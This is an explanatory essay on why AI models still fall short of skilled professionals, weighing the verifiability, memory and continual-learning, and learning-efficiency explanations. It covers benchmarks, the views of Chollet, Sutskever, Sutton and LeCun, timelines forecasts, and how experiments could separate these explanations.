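*Rethinking verifiability* distinguishes problems the model can check for itself, such as a program with its tests, from problems only the trainer can check, such as competition mathematics, where the trainer holds an answer key that the model won't have later. Both kinds give equally good scores in training, so if the training signal mattered most, models should do about equally well at both. Redwood Research's impression is that performance drops a lot from tasks the agent can check to tasks only the trainer can check, and much less from those to tasks that are hard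 for anybody to check. This is based on one person's experience, but it suggests that much of the models' advantage in software comes from checking during the work.

A commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggests another reason, which is that the longest of these projects are also easy to split up and delegate. The commenter expects weaker results on work that would be hard to delegate to a big team of people who know little about the project.

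Models still do badly at some tasks that are easy to check. Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, gives the example of someone who wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to drive or walk. The best models might say to walk. A larger example is operating a computer by sight, where a program can often check whether the right file ended up in the right folder, yet METR found time horizons many times shorter than in software. Karpathy also could not get models to simplify a small program of his any further, although a computer can count lines and run tests.

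Karpathy answers that a task has to be checkable and laboratories have to care about it. His example is chess, which GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5 because, he says, OpenAI had put a large amount of chess into the pretraining data. This amendment is sensible, but it makes the view harder to test. Any lag on a checkable task can be explained by a lack of training on it, and outsiders rarely know what laboratories trained on. The chess example also supports the data view at least as well, since chess has a perfect automatic score and yet the improvement came from extra examples.

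Some hard-to-check skills have also improved. The conversational skills in *Sotopia-RL* and *SAVOIR* are examples, but researchers built a signal for them where there had been none, so a supporter of this view could count them as confirmation. Judgement is harder for a supporter to explain. Redwood Research thinks that models' taste is poor but improving, mostly through better pretraining, at a rate two to three times slower than AI progress overall. If that's right, a missing signal slows a skill's improvement but doesn't stop it.

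A task may look uncheckable only because models can't yet attempt it well enough. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* gave 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, the same job of reproducing an AI safety experiment, and marked each attempt against 14 requirements. Almost every attempt failed on a pass-or-fail basis until GPT-5, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. In 2023 the attempts were so bad that a grader would have had little basis for ranking them, and the task would have looked impossible to train on. Once models could produce partly working versions, the same 14 requirements separated better attempts from worse ones. However, this was a single, code-heavy task with a known right answer, and there may be no similar list of requirements for a good research question. futureecon and Iyer point out that researchers can't rerun the history of technology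 inside a training environment to see which questions would have proved fruitful.

The biggest problem for this view is that people get very little signal too. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay gives the example of an entrepreneur starting a second company. Her first gave her a single pass-or-fail result after years of work, but she learned much more by noticing which customers hesitated and which hires were mistakes, and by changing her mind along the way. In an interview summarised in *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy* (2026), Karpathy similarly says that people seem to learn intellectual work by reflecting on it, and he doubts that more reinforcement learning on more kinds of task will be enough. Practitioners also carry what they learned into the next job, whereas Silver and Sutton observe that a model typically starts each new task with little or nothing from the last one.

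## The view that the missing ingredient is memory over long work

Some researchers think models match professionals on short tasks but fall behind on long ones because they retain too little from their work. Someone who starts a new job is usually much better at it after a month, because they have learned which client hates surprises, which part of the program breaks whenever someone changes it, and what their predecessor already tried. A model could do the same work for a month without improving, because its weights don't change after training. Its context window is also limited, so on a long job it can lose track of what it did that morning.

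The missing ability is continual learning, which means that a model keeps learning from experience after its developers finish training it. The best-known case for its importance is Patel's *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can.) Patel spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rated them five out of ten at tasks that should have suited them perfectly, and he had no way to make them better, whereas his human editors had become very good by noticing small things for themselves.

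Patel compares prompting a model to teaching the saxophone by giving each student a single attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes instructions for the next one, who has never touched the instrument. Nobody learns to play, however good the instructions become. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel about the problem.

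Unlike the data view, this one concerns things that developers could not sensibly collect in advance. In December 2025 Patel described a dinner at which a biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that training could easily solve that. Patel argues that each laboratory prepares slides in its own way and the next small task will be different again, so nobody would pay for a training set every time. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench*, a benchmark of how well agents learn from feedback during a task, starts from the similar premise that no fixed dataset can cover all the new tools and problems that keep appearing.

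### Window size, accurate use and lasting learning

People who say a model has a good memory may mean the size of its context window, how accurately it uses what is in the window, or what it keeps after the task ends.

The size of a context window measures only how much a model can take in at once. The largest Claude and GPT models take about a million tokens, roughly a dozen novels. An hour of video also uses about a million tokens, by Patel's estimate, so an agent that works by looking at a screen runs out of room much sooner than one that reads text.

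Accurate use means finding and applying the right piece of that material. Performance tends to fall as the context window fills. Amodei told Patel that this may happen partly because developers train a model on short contexts and then let customers use it with long ones.

Lasting learning is whatever carries over from one job to the next. A model with an enormous context window and perfect recall would still start the next job without any information from the last one, unless the harness loaded the old record.

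In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a benchmark in which agents repeatedly play a complicated card game, more context didn't reliably improve scores. Epoch AI tested five models with two settings. In one, the harness replaced the record with a summary whenever it reached 250,000 tokens, and in the other it waited until the context window was about 90% full. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher with the smaller limit, a difference of nearly three of the game's 21 objectives. Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 also did slightly better with the smaller limit, and GPT-5.6 Sol did about the same with both. Only Claude Fable 5 did better with the larger limit, by 11.9 points.

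### What happens when the window fills

The usual remedy is compaction, in which the model summarises a long record and carries on with only the summary. This keeps the main points but loses many of the reasons behind them. Suppose an agent spends three hours finding that a program crashes unless it loads two files in a particular order. The summary might read "fixed the crash in the loading code". Later the agent sees the odd-looking order, tidies it, and brings the crash back. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, often undid an improvement Patel had made with it because the summary didn't explain the reason for the change.

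Repeated compaction makes this worse, because each summary is partly a summary of earlier summaries. If a detail has a 90% chance of surviving each compaction, it has about a 35% chance of surviving ten.

An agent can avoid repeated compression by keeping notes in a file, which stays the same until the agent edits it. But the notes omit whatever the agent didn't think worth writing down, and they go out of date. Generality Labs, which audited the card-game benchmark for Epoch AI, found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes instead of the long-term strategy they needed.

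*When Memories Get Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains why good notes are hard to write. The model has to work out what it knows only from this job, guess what a fresh copy of itself would lack, and write that down briefly. The fresh copy then has to know when a note doesn't apply. According to the essay, Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, keeps bringing up notes that have nothing to do with the question.

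Searchable history keeps the whole record outside the context window, where the agent can search it. Little is lost, but the agent has to suspect there is something to find. An agent that has forgotten that the loading order was deliberate has no reason to search for the reason behind it. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it combined notes with searchable history in Codex, its programming agent. OpenAI said that earlier compactions could drop details about why a fix had failed, and that Astra could now retrieve requirements and test results missing from its notes.

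### What long-context tests measure

The same announcement gives results for MRCR v2, a retrieval test. The test hides eight very similar items in a long conversation, such as poems on one subject, and asks the model to reproduce a particular one, for instance the third.

| Length of the conversation | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| 512,000 to 1 million tokens | 73.8% | 96.3% |

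GPT-5.6 Sol clearly got worse in the longer conversations, and Astra hardly did. So for current models, losing track of information still in the context window explains less of the gap with skilled practitioners than it used to.

But the test leaves out most of what makes a long job difficult. The question specifies exactly what to look for, while a practitioner has to realise, unprompted, that something the client said two weeks ago rules out today's plan. Copying a passage is also easier than using it. In a long job, later requirements replace earlier ones and some results turn out to be wrong, so the agent has to know which parts of the record still hold. The test also fits entirely in the context window and ends with the question, so it can't measure what survives compaction or what a model would carry into its next job.

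### How small errors add up

Agents can fail at long tasks without forgetting anything. If a task has $n$ steps, each step succeeds with probability $p$, and any mistake ruins the result, the chance of finishing is $p^n$. For 318 steps, which is the average length of a task in one recent test of desktop software use:

$$0.99^{318} \approx 0.04 \qquad\qquad 0.999^{318} \approx 0.73$$

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right therefore finishes about 4% of such tasks, and one that gets 99.9% right finishes about 73%. The first agent could reach 73% without making fewer mistakes if it caught and repaired nine in ten of them. Only $0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.001$ of its steps would then leave a lasting error. The length of task it can finish half the time would also grow tenfold, from about 69 steps to about 693. This is one way time horizons can grow very fast while the agent seems only slightly better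 at any single step.

The formula assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that each has the same chance of failing whatever happened before. In real work, one error makes others more likely, so long tasks are harder than the formula implies. *OS-Marathon* (Wu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on repetitive office jobs of roughly 50 to 200 steps, such as entering a stack of receipts into an expense report. A receipt in the wrong field could displace later entries, and one wrong amount made the total wrong.

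Differences between tasks have the opposite effect, raising the completion rate for a given average reliability. Suppose an agent never errs on half of its tasks and gets 98% of steps right on the other half. Its average reliability is still 99% per step, but it finishes about 50% of the tasks, rather than the 4% it would finish if it were 99% reliable on every task. GPT-5's record on METR's tasks looks more like this than like random slips, because it completed some tasks every time and others never.

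An agent's checks are also not independent of its mistakes. An agent that misread the instructions will check its work against the same misreading, so it could catch nine in ten of its typos and still miss all of its misunderstandings.

Forgetting matters if reliability falls as the work goes on. An agent that gets 99.9% of steps right has about a 73% chance of finishing a 318-step task. If a compaction drops an important requirement after step 150 and the agent then gets only 99% of steps right, its chance falls to about 16%. An agent that never forgets but makes errors at a steady rate can fail just as often, so failure on long tasks is weak evidence for the memory view. Better evidence would be that an agent recovers once it gets the lost information back, or that shorter records help.

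Wu and colleagues tried something close to the latter, using a coordinating program to hand each receipt or similar item to a separate agent so that no agent had to deal with the whole record. On these tasks, at least, splitting the work this way made the results worse because later agents inherited the earlier ones' mistakes.

### Whether models get better with practice

The memory view predicts that success on paid projects will fall as the projects get longer, especially where the work depends on things learned along the way. It also predicts that models will perform like talented newcomers, matching other outsiders but trailing people who know the project. METR's comparison of outside testers with the maintainers of its code shows how much that knowledge can help.

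Better memory should also help a model that is otherwise the same, and there is some evidence that it does. Willison notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests, compared with 62.7% in the default one. In June 2026, Anthropic reported on models that could keep notes in files while playing the card game Slay the Spire. The files raised Claude Fable 5's performance three times more than they raised Opus 4.8's. Evidently, models that write better notes benefit more from being able to keep them.

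The most direct test is whether agents improve when they repeat a job, and the results changed quickly during 2026. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 played Earthborne Rangers up to 30 times. Epoch AI chose the game because it is obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorised it. The agents had the rulebook, could keep notes, and knew only the last games would count. Their scores stayed flat, far below the 20 out of 21 that an experienced player had reached.

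Some of the failures had little to do with memory. Careless play causes "fatigue", which uses up the player's cards and ends the day early. Expert players take about 0.6 points of fatigue a round, random play leads to 3.5, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both took 2.1. The agents also tried few of the possible starting decks, although they had plenty of practice games. When Epoch AI gave them an experienced player's advice, which should have made up for poor notes, they gained only 2 to 3.5 objectives. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

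Epoch AI then measured learning more carefully, by comparing an agent that played eight practice games before two scored ones with an agent that played only the two scored games. In July, practice made about no difference or lowered the results. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other frontier models gained two or three. Epoch AI also paid 15 people to play under similar conditions, and 13 finished. By the time GPT-6 Astra was released, the best models' average was above the median person's.

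Part of Astra's jump came from a single card that let it skip much of the strategy. Epoch AI has since banned the card, although its best human player had used it too. Even so, the models improved with practice while their weights stayed fixed, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that models cannot learn on the job. But ten games take a person 20 to 40 hours, which is closer to a first week at work than to the six months a new employee may need.

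### Whether notes could be enough

The strongest objection to the memory view is that models may not need to change their weights to learn on the job. *When Memories Get Good* makes this argument in full, and Amodei has made a similar one to Patel. After each task, the model would write a few short notes that always stay in its context window and detailed documents that it can look up. These would hold nearly everything particular to one employer, and the rest of the model would be the same for everyone.

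In the essay's illustrative calculation, a model with a context window of a million tokens reserves 500,000 for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of notes after each, the notes fill the other half in 50 days. By then a better model may be out, which would start from the notes, shorten them and continue the work. With only 1,000 tokens of notes a day, the space would last 500 days.

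The essay also suggests a way to train this skill. After finishing a practice task, a model writes notes, and fresh copies given those notes attempt the same task, similar tasks and unrelated ones. The score is the copies' performance minus a penalty for length. This would reward writing useful notes and ignoring irrelevant ones. The proposal is an untested sketch, but it needs no new kind of model.

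In his June 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, published by Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel considers the objection that a company could simply fit an employee's first six months into the context window. One of his answers is about storage. A model keeps a set of internal numbers for every token in its window. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, these take up 320 kilobytes per token, so a million tokens would need 320 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the model itself. Training left that model with about 0.075 bits for each token it had read, some 35 million times less than the window uses per token. Patel thinks human learning is more like training, in that people keep the lesson and let the details go. He concedes that newer designs already store the window in less space.

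Ordinary training needs far more examples than one job provides, which makes it hard to move lessons into the model's connections. Patel's example is the code-completion model in Cursor, a programming tool. It does learn from its users, but by practising one narrow prediction on more than 400 million requests a day. Training on a small amount of new material can also cause catastrophic forgetting, where a model loses old skills as it gains new ones. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports that Sutton considers this problem "totally curable", though he has a company to promote. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that recent research has brought this kind of learning closer than most people assume.

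Patel is most interested in self-distillation. After a long session, the model with the whole session in its window acts as teacher, and the same model without it is the student. The student attempts a task, and training adjusts it at each token toward what the teacher would have predicted:

$$L=\sum_{t} D\big(\,q(\cdot \mid \text{task}, x_{<t})\;\big\|\;q(\cdot \mid \text{session}, \text{task}, x_{<t})\,\big)$$

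Here $x_{<t}$ is what the student has written so far, and $D$ measures how far apart the two sets of predictions are. The method needs no outside score, and it gives a signal at every token instead of only at the end. It can only pass on what the teacher learned within the window, so it depends on the same ability as the note-taking proposal.

Patel has revised his forecasts as the evidence changed. In 2025 he gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032, and that December he thought it might take another five to ten years. In the June 2026 essay he sketched an early version for the end of 2027. An AI would work with someone for a week, then absorb what it had learned if they approved of the work.

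The disagreement is now mainly about how much of a job people can write down. A company's preferences, its past decisions and the quirks of its software fit easily into documents. Playing the saxophone is hard to write down, but most office work is less like it than Patel's analogy suggests. His own experience of writing with a model supports this. Its suggestions were bad for the first few paragraphs and became good once he had rewritten those paragraphs and shown it the results, but it lost that understanding when the session ended. A harness that saved his rewritten paragraphs word for word, instead of summarising them, might have kept a good part of it.

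## The view that something more basic is missing, and the view that nothing is

Developers know how to give existing models recorded demonstrations, automatic scores and better notes. Some well-known researchers think these won't be enough because the problem is how the models learn. In their view, models need far more practice than people to learn each new skill, and fail when the work no longer resembles that practice. Other researchers see the gaps closing as developers add computing power, improve training and write better harnesses, and expect the rest to close the same way.

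### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, who worked at Google and later co-founded ARC Prize, gave the first position its most precise form in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He objected to judging a system by its skill, because developers can buy skill. They can write chess strategy into a program, or let it play millions of games, and neither tells anyone how it would cope with a game it had never met. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new situations differ from that experience. In slightly simplified notation:

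$$I=\operatorname{Avg}_{T}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T\sum_{C}p_C\,\frac{G_{T,C}}{K_T+E_{T,C}}\right]$$

$T$ is a task, $\theta_T$ is the skill level the system must reach, and $\omega_T$ is a weight that makes skill on different tasks comparable. $C$ is a course of training that gets the system to that level, and $p_C$ is the probability of that course. $G$ is how much of the solution the system has to work out beyond its training. $K$ is what the system knew beforehand, and $E$ is what it learned from experience.

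Suppose a person and a model reach the same level on a task where $G$ is 0.6, and both start with a $K$ of 0.2. If the person needs an $E$ of 0.1 and the model needs 2.2, the fraction is 2.0 for the person and 0.25 for the model. They would get the same exam mark, but the person learned eight times as efficiently.

Only knowledge relevant to the task counts in $K$ and $E$. A model has read more than anyone could in many lifetimes, but most of that text has no bearing on a new puzzle, so the amount alone does not show that $K$ or $E$ is large. Outsiders rarely know whether the training included a similar puzzle. Chollet also defined these quantities by the length of the shortest program that solves the task, which nobody can compute in general, so any real test, including his own ARC, is an approximation.

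In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tried to find out what neural networks lack by building a puzzle-solver without a neural network. Their program, AlexNot, searches for short programs that explain a puzzle's examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles using 30 seconds of ordinary processor time on each. The top three competition entries of 2025 had scored about the same on a private set, at over 5,000 times the cost. AlexNot and the best of those entries together scored 31.53%, more than either did alone. So learning from a few examples can take very little computation, though AlexNot starts with hand-built pattern-matchers, which count toward $K$. The result is weaker evidence that frontier models need a component like AlexNot, since they have passed the human baseline on ARC-AGI-2.

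### What Sutskever, Sutton and LeCun think is missing

Ilya Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise far worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models are like a more extreme version of the first. This would explain why a model can score highly on programming tests yet introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second.

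Supporters of the data view and Sutskever agree that models need a great deal of practice at each skill. The supporters would supply that practice, while Sutskever sees the need for it as the fault. *Is Ilya's new model coming?* (Jiqizhixin, 2026) recounts that he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said that AI was returning to research. In his opinion, more data and computing would still help but would be unlikely to bring another leap of the same kind. His company had published no research by late August 2026, when Globes reported in *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) that its first product might be near.

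Richard Sutton argues that language models have no goals. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals by adapting one's behaviour. In a July 2026 speech reported by Jin (2026) in *Static data has hit a ceiling, and the next AI will rely on experience*, he said that developers train language models to behave like people, without a reward that would let the models judge their own actions. He concluded that they pass on human knowledge but cannot discover new knowledge.

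This is a fair description of pretraining. It fits current models less well, because developers now also train them by reinforcement learning, and models have proved previously unproved theorems. Sutton could reply that a proof checker provides the kind of experience he wants, and he cites AlphaProof as support. But the models that proved those theorems began by learning to predict human text, which he considers the wrong foundation.

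He has another argument, to which mathematics isn't relevant. Sequoia Capital summarises it as the "big world hypothesis", the idea that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's approximations need constant updating. If so, no fixed round of training can be enough, however large. Sutton also considers synthetic data (training material that AI generates) "a big mistake". He estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

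His alternative is OaK, for "options and knowledge". The agent picks out features of its situation, sets itself the problem of bringing each one about, and learns a skill for doing so. It can then plan in large steps by chaining these skills. *Turing laureate Richard Sutton: AI should evolve on its own like a baby* (Hu, 2026) reports that Sutton admits nobody can build this yet, and that general AI may take five, ten or even 20 years.

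Yann LeCun, a 2018 Turing Award winner who left Meta to found AMI Labs, calls language models a dead end, according to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. He thinks they lack a world model, a system that predicts how a situation will change in response to an action. AMI Labs uses a design called a joint-embedding predictive architecture. One network, $f$, turns what a camera sees into a short list of numbers, and another, $g$, predicts the next list from the current one and an action:

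$$\min_{f,g}\ \big\|\,g(f(o_t),a_t)-f(o_{t+1})\,\big\|^2$$

Here $o_t$ is the camera image at time $t$ and $a_t$ is the action. The system doesn't have to predict every pixel. A robot carrying a cup of tea can ignore the pattern of ripples, but it has to know that tipping the cup will spill the tea. The formula needs a safeguard because $f$ could reduce the error to zero by giving every image the same numbers. To plan, the robot tries out sequences of actions in $g$ and chooses the one whose predicted outcome is closest to its goal.

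LeCun repeated the argument in Seoul on 12 October 2026. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports his example that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams while robots struggle with chores that a ten-year-old does without training. *AI ruling humanity is science fiction* (Park Ji-eun, 2026) reports that he made a large concession at the same event, saying that today's AI replays accumulated human knowledge except in mathematics and software development. Answers are easiest to check in those two fields, so the exception fits the learning-signal view better than his own. The trouble robots have with chores also fits the data view, which attributes it to the lack of recorded human movement.

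Sutton thinks that people who picture world models as low-level physics simulators have misunderstood them. His example of a question a world model should answer is "If I take this job, will I be happy?" That is closer than LeCun's examples to what a skilled practitioner has to foresee, such as whether a client will accept a design or whether an experiment will be worth the money. But LeCun's design also leaves out low-level detail, so their views may differ less than their examples suggest.

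All three men run companies built on these ideas, and an investor in Sutton's company published the interview with him. People who say current methods are enough often have a similar financial interest in their own view.

### The case that nothing in particular is missing

People who think nothing more basic is missing argue mostly from past results. Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to expose poor learning efficiency, and GPT-6 Astra has now beaten the third set. It came close to a perfect score with a harness that preserved its reasoning. The standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it chooses, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed in the model, but the gain from the harness didn't require a new way of learning.

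Supporters also extrapolate trends. If the length of task that a model can finish doubles every $d$ days, after $t$ days it has grown by a factor of $2^{t/d}$. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 and about 210 days historically. These rates multiply the length by 6.5 and 3.3 over one year, and by about 276 and 37 over three years, so a modest disagreement about the rate soon matters more than the size of today's gap. Greenblatt had found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling, but reported in August that it hadn't happened.

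Extending the trend line assumes that new ideas will keep arriving at about the usual pace. The line already includes the effects of ideas researchers had along the way, such as reinforcement learning with automatic scores, which became a standard stage of training only in 2025. Extrapolation therefore doesn't show that the field needs no new ideas. The assumption of a steady pace is easier to believe than the claim that nothing is missing, and someone who agrees with Sutskever could accept much of it.

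People who expect current methods to go far also differ widely in their forecasts. In a November 2026 debate, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the AI researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

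### The forecast of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress, sharply shortened its forecasts on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI that a company would rather have, with no human researchers, than the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028, which would close nearly every gap with skilled practitioners. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, then the most bullish of them, had given only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

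Their main reason is an estimate by METR that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI speeds up progress 1.7 times, which is close to $2^{0.8}\approx1.74$. Making each employee 1.7 times as productive would speed up progress much less, because progress also depends on computing power for experiments, which more productive staff don't add.

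They then estimated the date of the superhuman researcher in several ways:

| What they extended or adjusted | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste, at the recent rate of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| The speed-up gained per point on an index of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
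| Their earlier model, keeping only the runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The dates agree fairly well, but the methods aren't independent, because most of them rely on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic and its staff have reported. METR would not have been surprised by any overall rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. With the same 80% share, AI's contribution would be about 1.2 to 2.4 times. The first method also assumes that research taste rises along with everything else, which someone who thinks models lack a basic ability would dispute.

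Under the most bullish version of the group's earlier model, a speed-up this large by November had less than a 4% chance. A result that surprising could mean that either the model or the measurement was wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that an estimate like METR's comes out this high 80% of the time when the speed-up is real. If it also comes out this high 10% of the time when the speed-up isn't real, a 4% chance rises only to 25%. If it does so only 2% of the time, the chance rises to about 63%. Lifland and colleagues also had good reason to doubt their model, so they could reasonably end up higher than either figure. But the forecast still depends heavily on how much one trusts a single estimate.

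Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the group's predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

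The forecast is also compatible with much of what Sutskever, Sutton and LeCun say. Even if models need a new way of learning, current methods might first produce a superhuman AI researcher that could find it. The disagreement is then about whether AI can do excellent research before anyone fixes the way it learns. Sutton would presumably say it can't, because it would be unable to discover knowledge, but LeCun has already exempted mathematics and software, which make up a large part of AI research.

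### Results that would count against each view

Chollet's version is the easiest to test. It would be weakened if a model learned unfamiliar tasks from no more experience than people need, and this has partly happened. ARC Prize announced that Astra had surpassed human performance on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels, and *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person. Whether Chollet's claim still holds for current models depends on whether they are as efficient outside small, rule-bound games.

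Sutskever thinks models generalise much worse than people. If developers trained a model heavily on programming and law and it improved about as much at bookkeeping and film editing, which they had not trained it on, that would be strong evidence that this is no longer true. Sutton's big world hypothesis would be weaker if a model with fixed connections, relying only on its notes, kept pace for a year with an employee in a changing job.

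If LeCun is right, robots built on language models will keep failing at chores nobody trained them for. Erdil expects AI to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027. This would count against LeCun only if the robots could do it without extensive practice at laundry, since the ten-year-old in his example needed none.

The clearest evidence against the view that nothing more basic is missing would be a gap that stayed the same size through several generations of models while developers worked hard to close it. The evidence would be stronger still if the gap then closed because a company such as Sutton's or LeCun's had changed how its models learn. The AI Futures forecast can be tested sooner. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher and without a deliberate slowdown, its central prediction will have been wrong. The forecast called its prediction only "likely",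 so one miss wouldn't refute it, but the further progress fell short, the more doubt there would be about its methods.

### New tests and temporary gaps

Either side can protect its view from evidence. People who think something basic is missing can do so by moving to a new test whenever models pass the old one. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that Astra's result was impressive but not proof of general intelligence, and that he suspected there would be many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He also found the result "*extraordinarily* vindicating", because Astra had solved the games by building symbolic models of how they worked, which he had advocated for nearly a decade. If a failure would have confirmed his doubts and a success confirms his theory, the test could not have gone against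 him. He did say he thinks it is still open how robust the ability is and whether it extends to work that is hard to check.

Testers often have good reason to write new tests, because a puzzle that developers have trained on no longer measures how a model copes with novelty. ARC Prize has also proposed a stopping point, saying that general AI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. That is a good rule because it can be satisfied. But Case and Danger describe the next test, ARC-AGI-4, as being about open-ended innovation, which few ordinary people find easy. A model could do badly on such a test because innovation is hard, even if it learns as well as people do.

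People who think nothing is missing can make their view impossible to disprove by calling every remaining gap temporary without saying when it will close. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, announced in September that general AI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of Astra that he thought "we're there". The AGI Society points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Blaming the harness for every low score also makes the view impossible to disprove, since there is always a better harness to try.

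Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what length of task would amount to fully automated coding, or whether any finite length would. A forecast based on task length could therefore track a trend for years without establishing whether the gap had closed. They now prefer to track how much AI speeds up engineers, $u$, by estimating how quickly $u-1$ doubles. If engineers with AI work twice as fast today and $u-1$ doubles every six months, they will work three times as fast in six months and five times as fast in a year. This method gives a dated prediction, but it depends on measuring $u$ well.

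The phrase "new idea" is just as vague. If a company released a model that updated its connections every night from the day's work, Sutton could say that it had finally adopted continual learning, and his opponents could say that it had improved its training. To test the dispute, both sides would have to agree beforehand on which changes count as new ideas, such as learning during use or predicting the results of actions as LeCun proposes, and then see whether models without them still fall short of skilled people.

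## How experiments can separate these explanations

An experiment can show which explanation fits a particular gap if researchers change one thing about the model or its working conditions and hold everything else fixed. Suppose a model finishes 40% of a set of jobs and practitioners finish 80%. Researchers give the same model a better way to keep notes, with the same jobs, time limit and grader, and it finishes 70%. If $s_0$ is the model's score before the change, $s_1$ its score afterwards and $h$ the human baseline, the share of the gap that the change closed is

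$$c=\frac{s_1-s_0}{h-s_0}$$

Here that is 30/40, or 75%. Comparing successive commercial models rarely gives such an answer, because developers usually change several things at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra.

### What failed runs reveal

Counting the errors in records of failed runs can point to the wrong cause, though it looks easier than running an experiment. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, had people mark the first mistake in 2,518 agent runs on software, computer and science tasks, and had AI judges classify 6,967 mistakes. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 45% of the mistakes, but about two-thirds of these followed from an earlier problem. The first mistake was most often one of reasoning or planning. Mistakes also clustered. In software tasks, 40% of the steps after a wrong step were also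 wrong, compared with 3% of the steps after a correct one.

Such classifications are rough. Two AI judges agreed fairly well on the broad family of a mistake (0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly on its exact type (0.30). Rahman and colleagues conclude that how agents fail depends on the task and its feedback, not on the harness. But most of their runs came from existing collections in which the harnesses had worked on different tasks, so the records can't cleanly separate the effect of the harness from that of the task.

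Classifying a failure also doesn't establish its cause. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) attributed 27.5% of failures by older models to limited memory, overlooked instructions and false assumptions. An agent might overlook an instruction because a compaction dropped it, which would fit the memory explanation. It might also do so because it never practised jobs long enough for early instructions to matter, which would be a lack of data or of a learning signal.

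### The same model in another harness

A harness controls which information stays available to the model, so changing the harness is the most direct test of the memory explanation. This experiment is also inexpensive because it requires no training.

*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) ran this test on medical work with five open-weight models. The 107 tasks involved calculating clinical scores, finding facts in long patient histories, processing clinical data and using hospital and insurance websites. Each model attempted every task three times in each of five harnesses, including Codex and Claude Code, for a total of 8,025 runs. The time limit and the model's server settings stayed the same.

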